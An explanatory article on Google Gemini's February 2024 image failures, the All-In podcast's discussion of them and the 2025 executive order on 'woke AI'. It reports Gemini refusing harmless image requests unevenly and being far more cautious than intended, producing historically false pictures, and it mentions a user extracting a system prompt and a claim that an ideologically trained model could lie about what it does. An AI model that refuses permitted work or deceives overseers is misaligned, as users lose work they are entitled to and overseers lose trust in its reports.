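# The All-In Podcast on Google Gemini's images and "woke AI" (February 2024), and the federal policy that followed

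## What Gemini did in February 2024, and why

Episode 167 of the All-In podcast, a show on technology and business, came out on 23 February 2024. Its four hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are all technology investors. From 49:37 to 77:17, they discussed the pictures of people that Google's chatbot Gemini had begun to produce that month. The segment is titled "Google's AI disaster" in the show notes (All-In Podcast, 2024).

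Gemini drew the Founding Fathers as Black men, the pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Requests for white people often failed outright. The hosts attributed this to ideology that Google's staff had built into the product, and a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" cites the same images. How far the hosts and the order are right depends on what went wrong inside Gemini, which Google has only partly explained.

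### The sequence of events

On 1 February 2024, Google added free image generation in English to its chatbot, then called Bard. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates answers to written prompts. For pictures it used a separate image model, Imagen 2. Google's launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, describes filters against violent and sexual content and against images of named people, but does not mention the ethnic mix of the people the tool would draw. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

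The post on X that first drew wide attention involved requests with no historical setting. 9to5Google reported that a user had asked for Australian, American, British and German women and got women with darker skin all four times. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, could fairly reply that the pictures were not incorrect, since such women exist.

That defence did not work for the images of Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes that users posted on Wednesday 21 February. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) collected several of these posts. One user reported that asking for more historically accurate Founding Fathers made the pictures less accurate. Another had made a game of trying to get Gemini to produce a white man and had not yet succeeded. Gemini also refused requests unevenly. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation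 feature overcorrected for diversity* describes a request for a "glamour shot" that worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but failed for a white one.

Krawczyk replied the same day that Google designed the feature to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them". On Thursday 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. On Friday it published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search engine. The All-In episode appeared the same day. Its show notes link to Google's AI principles and several posts on X, but not to Raghavan's explanation.

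Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) contains the full memo, which Google confirmed. Raghavan had called some images inaccurate or offensive, but Pichai went further and conceded that Gemini's responses had "shown bias", without saying of what kind. The memo also covered Gemini's written answers, one of which had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail.

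Gemini's feature for generating images of people stayed off for six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced its return with a new image model, Imagen 3 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). Paying users got it first, in English only. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions improved tests and red-teaming, and rules out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors.

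### From request to picture

Developers had a reason to intervene in how image models depict people. An image model learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and tends to exaggerate the associations in them. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. A classifier labelled 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the American workforce at the time were white.

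One remedy is to retrain the model on a more varied set of pictures, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper one is to change the user's request before it reaches the model. OpenAI did this in July 2022, after users complained that its DALL-E 2 model drew chief executives as white men. According to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), OpenAI's system added terms such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without showing them the additions. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* argues that variety also makes commercial sense, because a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to satisfy them the first time.

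OpenAI's later model, DALL-E 3, shows how the method worked, because users could read the rewritten prompts. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked it for a banana, an LLM first expanded the request into several lines about ripeness, curve and a white background. Their request for "a group of rich people" became a prompt that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they asked only for "rich people", the word "diverse" did not appear and the picture showed little ethnic variety. Twenty requests for "a successful person" produced twenty young white men in business clothes. Whatever its exact form, the rule seems to have depended on the wording of the request and very little on its meaning.

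If Gemini worked in a similar way, an LLM turned the user's request into one or more fuller descriptions, adding ethnicity or sex where the user had given none, and Imagen 2 then generated images from those descriptions.

Krawczyk and Raghavan both used the example of "a person walking a dog". The user hasn't said who the person is, and all kinds of people walk dogs. The LLM might send on "an elderly Asian man walking a terrier" and "a young Black woman walking a greyhound". Both pictures fit the request, and a varied set is more useful than four near-identical pictures.

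The same rule applies to "a German soldier in the 1930s", because the user has again named no ethnicity. The LLM might send Imagen 2 the prompt "an Asian woman in a German army uniform of the 1930s", and Imagen 2 draws what the prompt describes. The mistake comes earlier, when the rule treats the lack of an ethnic label as meaning that any ethnicity will do. The country, date and army already leave few plausible ethnicities. Likewise, "pope" implies a man, and "Founding Fathers" refers to a particular group of men whose portraits survive. A rule that looks only for an explicit label would miss all of this. It would also miss the phrase "historically accurate", which may be why adding it did not help. Ars Technica reproduced inaccurate results from a request for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

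### What Google confirmed, and what others inferred

In his post, Raghavan attributed the failure to tuning, which means adjusting a trained model, or the instructions around it, so that it behaves as its developer wants. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexual images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a request didn't specify what kind of people to show. He wrote that the tuning to show a range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

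The first fault explains the soldiers and the popes. The second, excess caution, is meant to explain the refusals. It might well stop a chatbot from drawing couples by ethnicity, but it does not explain why Gemini would draw a Chinese couple and not a white one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, but he did not say how it came to treat one group differently.

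He also did not mention prompt rewriting. Accounts of it come from people outside Google or unnamed people inside it. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to do something similar" to OpenAI's 2022 technique, partly because a user on X claimed to have got Gemini to describe its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and that users normally do not see. Such a description is weak evidence, because an LLM can produce plausible instructions that do not exist. Platformer reported the rewriting as fact. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, wrote more carefully in Time that there was "likely a submodule" designed to show darker skin tones.

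*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's article in the newsletter Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with unnamed employees. By this account, the chatbot passed each image request to a second, smaller LLM used only to rewrite it. Google had trained that model on examples from a third LLM, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The second LLM would turn a request for "an auto mechanic" into a list of prompts: an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model checked these prompts against rules on subjects such as self-harm and children, generated the pictures, and then checked the pictures too. Solana's sources also said that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch.

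Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Google has not confirmed his account. Still, the rewriting he describes fits the pictures and matches what OpenAI was visibly doing with DALL-E 3, so Gemini very probably used some form of it. The three-model design and the early warnings are much less certain. The warnings matter more to the dispute that followed because, if they were given, Google released the feature knowing about the fault.

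### Whether Google could have avoided it

Experiments since then suggest that the trade-off is real and that developers can largely remove it. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test from 756 groups of participants in historical events. They scored each picture on how many of seven racial groups it correctly showed as present or absent. They could not include Gemini, because Google had switched off its images of people. DALL-E 3 scored 65% with no special instruction and about 56% when the prompt included a phrase asking for diversity. When an LLM first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added what it found to the prompt, the score rose to about 69% with the diversity phrase still in place.

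Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had general-purpose LLMs rewrite prompts for several image models. With one of these models, Stable Diffusion 3.5, three of the four LLMs raised the share of people of colour in pictures of various jobs from 25% to around 55%. Peinl also tried five prompts from the viral Gemini posts, and concluded that historically false pictures were possible but not very likely, even without much work on the instructions. A capable LLM can often recognise that a request is historical, so rewriting need not produce Asian soldiers in the German army. If Solana's sources are right, Google used a small model trained specifically to add diversity, which may have left less room for such judgement.

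Dave Willner, who had recently been OpenAI's head of trust and safety, took much the same view at the time. He told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that a good one would need to handle both history and a present in which not every chief executive is a white man. "It is solvable but it will be a lot of work," he said, and he guessed that Google's staff had lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. Mitchell thought Google had foreseen one embarrassment, a tool that drew only white people, but had not worked through the other obvious requests users would make.

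The original problem has not gone away either. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people at work with four generations of Stable Diffusion and found no steady improvement in how often the models drew women. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested a later Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, with bare requests such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people it drew were white. Balestri used Google's developer interface, so the chatbot may behave differently, but this result is very close to the default that the 2024 tuning was supposed to prevent.

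### Trust and safety, and AI safety

The word "safety" in Willner's old job title causes a good deal of confusion in this story. Trust and safety staff write and enforce a company's rules on harmful or offensive content, such as whether a chatbot may draw a naked celebrity. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. The two fields have different histories and mostly different people. In the week of the Gemini pause, Platformer also noted that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was forming an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment out of its existing safety teams.

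The tuning that spoiled Gemini's pictures falls under content rules. Solana's sources attributed it mainly to Google's Responsible AI team, a separate group from the trust and safety staff, whom they described as more pragmatic. Their account doesn't involve researchers who work on loss of control.

The terms do overlap, though, and Google's own staff mixed them. Krawczyk called the planned correction to the historical pictures "part of the alignment process". Among AI safety researchers, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Tuning, one of the main tools for this, can make a model less likely to deceive its operators or more likely to draw a varied set of dog walkers. A user who sees a false picture of the Founding Fathers cannot tell which department was responsible.

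## What the hosts argued

The All-In hosts first blamed the people who had built Gemini, without distinguishing between departments. They reached this conclusion by discussing Google's published AI principles. The core of the argument takes up about two of the 28 minutes.

The episode quotations here come from All-In Predictions' *E167* (2025), a page that lists the hosts' forecasts with the passages containing them. TubeGraph, a machine-generated summary, has timestamps for the discussion but doesn't name the speakers, so some of the points below are attributed to "the hosts" collectively.

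### From Google's principles to Gemini's pictures

The hosts opened the segment at 49:37 with complaints on X about Gemini's pictures, and added that Gemini put the word "diverse" into answers when nobody had asked for it. According to Recall's *E167* (2024), another machine-made summary, they also said Google rushed Gemini out because critics had called the company slow to release products. That explanation doesn't depend on ideology, and it is close to Willner's guess that Google's staff had lacked the time to do the job properly. But most of the segment is about ideology and company culture.

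At about 53:55 the hosts turned to Google's AI principles. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) lists "Be socially beneficial" first, and other principles cover bias and safety. The hosts argued that accuracy should come first for any AI product (54:47). They said phrases like "socially beneficial" were vague and political, which let Google's AI team bring in its own preferences (55:00). In their view, the result was a model with a very left-wing outlook that reflected its makers' biases, and Google should admit this (55:40).

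The complaint about vagueness is fair. In the first principle, Google committed to considering "a broad range of social and economic factors" and to proceeding where it believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Two employees with opposite politics could both follow that and build quite different products. But a vague rule only gives staff the opportunity to bring in their preferences. The hosts' evidence that staff had done so was mainly Gemini's output, and the pictures have more than one explanation. Somebody at Google clearly chose to make Gemini vary the people it drew, and that choice reflects its makers' values, but it doesn't follow that anybody wanted Gemini to draw Asian soldiers in the German army of the Second World War.

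### The changed meaning of "safety"

One of the hosts argued in the same passage, at about 54:09, that AI safety used to mean preventing harm from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but now meant protecting users from seeing the truth. TubeGraph's summary does not identify the speaker.

Some later reporting on Google supports him. In an account of Gemini published after the episode, Solana wrote that the models that added ethnicities to users' requests were part of a "safety" architecture. One person close to that system told Solana that diversity took up "probably half of our engineering hours". The quotation marks around "safety" are Solana's, so it seems likely but not certain that Google's engineers used the word this way. If so, Google had put a rule about the ethnic mix of pictures in the same category as rules about self-harm.

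But the remark goes too far in two ways. Much of what content rules block has nothing to do with truth. A chatbot that refuses to draw a real person naked, for example, hides no fact. The older safety work, on loss of control, had also not stopped, and Google DeepMind was organising its safety researchers into a new group that same week. "Safety" had gained a second meaning without losing the first, so a listener who is told that AI safety is a polite name for censorship may dismiss the work on loss of control as well.

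Sacks later connected the two meanings. In May 2026 he argued that an AI trained to lie for ideological reasons could also "lie to us about what it's doing", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*.

### One answer instead of twenty links

People had accused Google's search engine of bias for years, but the hosts thought a chatbot was worse. Friedberg gave part of the reason, according to Shortform (2024), a summary that does name some speakers. Google's old business was retrieving information by indexing and ranking web pages, he argued, whereas a chatbot interprets information by combining material from many sources, and its developer has to make editorial decisions about how it answers.

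The example in the episode was IQ scores by race (56:53). Google's search engine returned figures with disclaimers, but Gemini declined to give any, on the grounds that the tests may be biased and the figures may encourage stereotypes. The hosts treated this as Google suppressing data to eliminate stereotypes. But ChatGPT refused too, as they noted, so the refusal can't be evidence of anything peculiar to Google's culture. According to Recall, the hosts also touched on how hard it is to decide how to measure intelligence. Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's one-paragraph answer should include any of that dispute, whereas a search engine can leave it to the pages it links to.

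The hosts completed their argument near the end of the segment, at 1:16:44, by saying that the same amount of political slant does more damage in a chatbot than in Google's search results. A search page has some twenty links, so a user who distrusts the first can scroll down to the eighth. A chatbot gives one answer, and the user may never learn what it omitted.

This argument holds whatever one thinks of Google's politics, and it would apply equally to a chatbot with a conservative slant or one whose developer had made a mistake. It is weaker for a chatbot that shows its sources, one of the remedies the hosts discussed.

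### Where the hosts differed

All four wanted a more accurate Gemini. They disagreed about what stood in the way.

Sacks blamed the beliefs of the people in charge, which he did not expect to change. On whether Google would get rid of the bias, he said, "No, they're going to make it more subtle." He expected the company to keep the ideology it had used to train the model and reduce the symptoms until they were "harder to call out". All-In Predictions also attributes this passage to him.

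That forecast is hard to test, because the absurd pictures would disappear whether Google had fixed the problem or only hidden it. Telling the two apart would require comparing answers to many matched questions, such as the same request about politicians of both parties, rather than collecting more strange pictures from X. Sacks's worry is still reasonable, since a slight slant that nobody notices could influence more people than an obviously absurd picture.

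Friedberg, who was more relaxed, wanted users to decide how much filtering they got, for instance by choosing between raw data and a more cautious answer (58:10). He argued that a general question-and-answer service could succeed only "if they enable some degree of personalization", because under any single policy every user would eventually get an answer they found unacceptable and leave. Recall's summary includes the related idea that the chatbot could first ask users what they preferred.

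Friedberg expected a competitor to take Google's customers if Google did not improve. He did not think that the market was "going to fail us on this one". He compared the chatbots of early 2024 to web search in 1996 and expected people to laugh within months at how bad they had been. Sacks described a company that would get better at concealment, whereas Friedberg described an immature product in a competitive market. Concealment would not matter much in such a market because users could go elsewhere, but this assumes they would notice a reason to leave, which Sacks doubted.

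User settings also solve only part of the problem. They suit questions on which people's values differ, such as how much context should accompany a sensitive statistic, but they can't make an image of a Black Founding Father historically accurate. Users could also choose to hide true statistics that they find uncomfortable.

Palihapitiya saw a business opportunity in AI models' tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as facts. He wanted Google to become the company whose models didn't. "So when everybody else hallucinates, you can trust Google," he said at 1:07:20, imagining the company's pitch. He thought such a company could be worth $10 trillion. He proposed that Google spend enormous sums licensing good training data from its owners. All-In Predictions puts his proposal at tens of billions of dollars a year, while TubeGraph puts it at $100 billion. Solana put Google's yearly profit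 at about $80 billion, so the higher figure would have exceeded it.

Better data would help with hallucinations, but it wouldn't address the failure that prompted the discussion. Gemini's models could already draw George Washington without a licensed archive. As far as anyone outside Google can tell, a rule for adding variety overrode that ability, and it would have overridden licensed data just as easily.

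Friedberg also disagreed that buying data could give one company control over information. He thought the open internet held enough that "there isn't going to be a monopoly on information". If he was right, Google's competitors could also build reliable models without matching its spending, and Palihapitiya's trillions would be harder to earn.

Calacanis's position is the least clear of the four. Shortform credits him with observing that Gemini gave ambiguous answers to political questions, a complaint more about accuracy and usefulness than about ideology. At 1:10:56 a host, probably Calacanis, proposed that Gemini give citations, as the AI search company Perplexity does, and set out the arguments on both sides of a disputed topic. Neither TubeGraph nor Recall attributes the proposal to him. It is the most modest of the remedies, and it best answers the point about search because it gives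 users back some of the links. It does not remove the slant altogether, since someone still has to choose the sources.

The hosts also described Gemini's pictures as a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic culture. They borrowed the description, apparently from the investor Paul Graham, one of whose posts appears in the show notes. They argued that a bad culture could spread at Google without consequences because search made so much money (1:04:41). One proposal was to cut 50–60% of the workforce (1:11:51). By Solana's count, Google employed more than 150,000 people, so this meant at least 75,000 jobs.

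Google's managers could have carried out every remedy in TubeGraph's list without a new law. The hosts also saw "an opportunity for many models to proliferate", including open-source ones, which outside developers can run and modify. At 1:14:19, they worried that federal intervention and regulatory capture could harm this competition. Regulatory capture happens when established companies get regulators to write rules that protect them.

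### The follow-up a week later

The hosts returned to Google in episode 168, on 1 March 2024, after Pichai's memo to staff had become public. The show notes (All-In, 2024) list a chapter of about 23 minutes (5:55 to 29:17) titled "Should Sundar be fired, AI safety team's power, RIF [reduction in force, or layoffs] potential, stock pressure, and more". The next 11 minutes are about human resources departments.

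In the first episode, the hosts mostly drew conclusions about Gemini's makers from its answers. In the later episode, they discussed claims about how those people worked. According to NotesCast's *E168* (2024), the hosts described a powerful diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) group that could override the managers responsible for a product, partly through legal threats. They also said DEI staff sat in product meetings, and compared them to commissars, the officials who enforced the Communist Party's line in Soviet institutions. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E168* (2024) links this to a lack of honest feedback, because engineers could see that something was wrong with Gemini but were afraid to say so.

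The hosts used James Damore as their example of what could happen to a dissenter. Google fired him in August 2017 after he wrote a ten-page memo criticising its diversity policies, according to Public, a newsletter critical of Google. That was more than six years before the episode and had nothing to do with Gemini. The hosts also drew support from posts on X. The show notes link to one by Shaun Maguire, a former investor at Google Ventures who had accused the company of letting race and gender affect promotions, and to one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to NotesCast, Andreessen held that Google had programmed the bias on purpose.

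Google intended Gemini to show a range of people, as Raghavan had admitted a week earlier. But nothing in the summaries of the episode suggests that the hosts had evidence that anyone intended it to produce false pictures of history.

Solana's interviews, which he published a few days later, support part of the hosts' account. Almost everyone he spoke to used the phrase "culture of fear", and he reported that Google expected product managers to consult internal groups of activists on new tools. One engineer told him that the company could cut its headcount by half and "nothing would change". But unlike the hosts, Solana thought the ideology was a symptom and the larger problem was that nobody was in charge. Google's teams were so isolated from each other that human resources was one of the few departments connecting them, and it gained influence because no one else was exercising any. If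 he was right, removing the DEI staff would leave most of the problem in place.

The hosts considered that remedy and several others. According to Recall's *E168* (2024), they discussed whether the "structural changes" in Pichai's memo might include layoffs and the end of the DEI group, though Pichai promised neither in the memo. They also thought that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, might have to step in. The chapter title raises the question of whether Google should fire Pichai, and Summify's *E168* describes doubts about his leadership and a possible need for a shake-up at the top. Neither amounts to a joint demand for his removal.

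Palihapitiya took the strongest position on human resources, saying his own companies had no such departments. He said managers hired directly, employees designed their own benefits and an outside law firm handled serious complaints. The hosts objected to DEI rather than to diversity itself. According to Recall's summary, they thought DEI had come to mean only race and gender, when differences in background, experience and ways of thinking did more for a team.

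Friedberg again steered the discussion away from ideology, saying that investors cared less about DEI than about whether Google could compete in AI. The company's shares had fallen about 5% in a week and were trading at 17 times expected 2025 earnings, a lower multiple than those of other large technology companies, even though Google was still growing. Google also had a lot to lose, since it held about 92% of the search market.

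Fortune (2024) had described the same pressure two days before. Google seemed to have lost the head start it gained by buying DeepMind a decade earlier, OpenAI had just shown its video generator Sora, and investors were pushing companies like Google to bring AI products to market quickly. That pressure may have contributed to the failure, since a company in a hurry is more likely to release a feature without testing it on requests such as a picture of a pope. The hosts had also mentioned haste in the first episode.

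The hosts also returned to the licensing idea. Google had reportedly agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the hosts discussed such deals as a new version of the fees Google already paid other companies for search traffic. Reaching $100 billion a year would take more than 1,600 deals of that size.

### Which teams the hosts blamed

In episode 167 the hosts blamed the model's creators, whom TubeGraph calls Google's "AI team", and the company's culture. Nothing in the summaries of the two episodes shows that they blamed Google's trust and safety staff. The remark about "safety" was a complaint about the word, and no summary connects it to a particular department.

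In episode 168 the hosts named the DEI group, human resources and the Responsible AI team, which they described as enforcing diversity principles. The Responsible AI team is presumably the "AI safety team" in the chapter title. If so, whoever wrote the show notes used "AI safety" in the stretched sense that one of the hosts had objected to a week earlier.

Solana's sources also blamed Responsible AI, but added that the trust and safety staff working on Gemini were separate from those elsewhere at Google and had not started from the policies the search team had developed over many years. A new team may therefore have contributed to the problem in a more ordinary way, by writing rules without using what the company already knew. In April 2024, Pichai announced a reorganisation of the company in *Building for our AI future*, with Responsible AI as one of its four parts.

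## How the argument reached federal policy

None of the four hosts worked for the government when they discussed Gemini in February 2024. Donald Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that one of them, David Sacks, would be his White House adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sacks took up the post on 23 January 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *David Sacks*. He remained a host of All-In, and the show notes for its episode of 30 May 2025 still cited the February 2024 coverage of Gemini.

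On 17 July 2025, *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* (Ramkumar and Linskey, 2025) reported that officials were preparing to require political neutrality from AI companies with federal contracts. Trump signed the order six days later, at a Washington summit that All-In hosted with the Hill and Valley Forum, a bipartisan technology group. The speakers included the treasury and commerce secretaries and Nvidia's chief executive, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Trump told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

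The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. It proposed removing references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from federal guidelines on AI safety, as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) noted. The proposal fits the complaint in episode 167 that "safety" had come to cover content rules.

### What the order requires

In the purpose section of Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples. The first is plainly about Gemini, though he doesn't name it. He says "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model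 asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump explained the Gemini images by saying that the developer had trained the model "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is about half right. Google did tune the feature for variety, but Raghavan described overlooking historical cases, which isn't the same as deciding that accuracy mattered less. If the early warnings that Solana reported were real, Trump's explanation is closer to the truth.

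The binding part is narrower than the purpose section. Federal agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** An LLM must answer truthfully when users seek "factual information or analysis". It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
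- **Ideological neutrality.** An LLM must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. New contracts must require compliance. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the system out of service. Agencies need to add these terms to existing contracts only where practicable.

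Vendors can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement fairly easily, by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Trump told OMB to avoid requiring them to hand over model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The order doesn't apply to chatbots that companies sell to the public. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market.

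### The February 2024 Gemini under these rules

Suppose the National Park Service had bought Gemini in February 2024 on these terms, and an employee had asked it to draw the Founding Fathers for a leaflet.

The order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". Imagen 2 generated pictures, so the order would not have applied to it. The agency would decide whether to extend the principles to image models, under factors that OMB would set later. But the chatbot ran on an LLM, and an LLM very likely rewrote the employee's request. If so, the mistake arose in a part of the product that the order covers. Google's lawyers might reply that the rewritten prompt went to Imagen 2 and was never a response to the user.

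If the agency overcame that obstacle, it would have a good case under the truth-seeking principle. A request for a picture may not count as seeking factual information, but the duty to prioritise historical accuracy isn't limited to requests that do, and a picture of a Black Founding Father breaches it on any ordinary reading.

It is less clear whether the picture breached the neutrality principle. Google intended the variety, and the purpose section counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, so the agency could argue that Google had deliberately encoded an ideological judgment. But the exception could apply if the employee had asked for a diverse group, because the user would then have prompted the judgment. It could also apply if Gemini had displayed the rewritten prompt, as DALL-E 3 did, because the user could then readily have seen the judgment.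 In either case, Gemini could have drawn the same picture without breaching the neutrality principle, but the requirement of historical accuracy would still have ruled it out.

Google would probably have kept the contract anyway. It stopped Gemini from generating images of people within about a day of the posts that made the images notorious, well within any reasonable period for correcting a fault.

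The neutrality principle also does not address the problem Google was trying to fix. The mostly white faces that Balestri got from a later Google model probably came from its training images, not from an instruction. A developer who leaves that default in place has not intentionally encoded anything, but one who corrects it may have.

### How much the podcast mattered

There is good evidence that Sacks shaped the order. Ramkumar and Linskey's unnamed sources called him and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, its "architects", and said that the trend the Gemini images represented had troubled both men. Sacks himself wrote on X that when colleagues asked him during the drafting how to define "woke", he told them there was "only one person to call", Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist known for fighting DEI programmes. Rufo replied that he had also helped to identify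 DEI ideologies in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report reprinted by The Star.

The podcast's own influence is harder to establish. In *Trump's 'AI Action Plan'*, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) wrote that the administration's AI agenda "started coalescing on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires". They quoted Sacks saying in 2024 that AI had been "so programmed with diversity and inclusion" that it could not answer accurately. But they also listed Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Vice President JD Vance and Republican lawmakers among those who took up the story. Andreessen told a podcast in December 2024 that the Gemini images were "100% intentional".

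The wording of the order also suggests several sources. A New York Post headline on 21 February 2024 had listed the Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings together two days before All-In discussed them, so a drafter could have taken the examples from the newspaper or from almost any account of the affair. Musk uses "truth-seeking" to describe the mission of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. The definition of "woke" came at least partly from Rufo. The hosts had argued in episode 167 that accuracy should come first for any AI product, which is close to the truth-seeking principle, but they had also worried that federal intervention would harm competition.

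All-In's role at the summit shows that the show had access to the White House, but not that it wrote the policy. The podcast probably mattered mainly because Sacks was on it. He had made the argument publicly since February 2024 and then took a job where he could act on it. Without the episode, Trump would still have had the Gemini images, Musk's complaints and a wider campaign against DEI, and he might well have signed something similar.

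### Objections and replies

The order defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not "neutral", "partisan" or "ideological", the words a dispute would be about. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations on AI, asked Michigan Public whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination was now "a politically charged discussion". Under the truth-seeking principle, a chatbot should give the medical evidence plainly. An official who regarded vaccination as a partisan subject might object to the same answer under the neutrality principle, and the order gives no method for resolving the conflict.

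The administration's reply is in the order itself, where Trump told OMB to allow for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. These instructions make compliance easier but don't clarify the standard, and officials have as much room as vendors to interpret a vague term.

Critics also objected to the pressure on vendors. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that the White House was taking "a softer but still coercive route" than China, where regulators approve AI models before release. He expected companies to censor themselves to keep federal money. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that the order was "pretty light touch, frankly", because it "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires developers to disclose deliberate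 efforts to steer a model.

Chilson overlooks the truth-seeking principle, which disclosure can't satisfy, but he is broadly right about the neutrality clause. But officials have described the policy in harsher terms than its text does. Trump said at the summit that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", and did not mention disclosure. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". A cautious company may respond to these statements as well as to the contract. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already met the requirements.

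*Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order unconstitutional. He also accused Republicans of relying on anecdotes and ignoring Grok, which had told a user that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's description of its own training is weak evidence, for the same reason that Gemini's supposed system prompt is.

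The free-speech question depends largely on whether the government is acting as a customer or a regulator. A customer may specify the product it wants, but American courts are more suspicious when the government uses a contract to control what a company says outside it. The order applies only to models that agencies buy, which helps the administration's case. But developers often sell nearly the same model to everyone, so a change made for an agency can reach the public. Sahota suggested that companies might build separate "anti-woke" versions for the government, which would reduce that problem at some expense.

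### From guidance to contracts

OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. OMB published it on 11 December, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

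Every agency buying an LLM must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a "model card", instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, the vendor's tests for political bias, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. For image generators, agencies should, "where practicable", use the guidance to decide what documents to request.

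In the Gemini example, Google could have supplied all four basic items without mentioning a rule that added ethnicities to users' requests. The Park Service would have learned of the rule in advance only if it had asked for the system prompts or if Google had volunteered the information.

The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions on 8 May 2026 in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language that its components can adapt to the risk of each purchase. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told the components that compliance was mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

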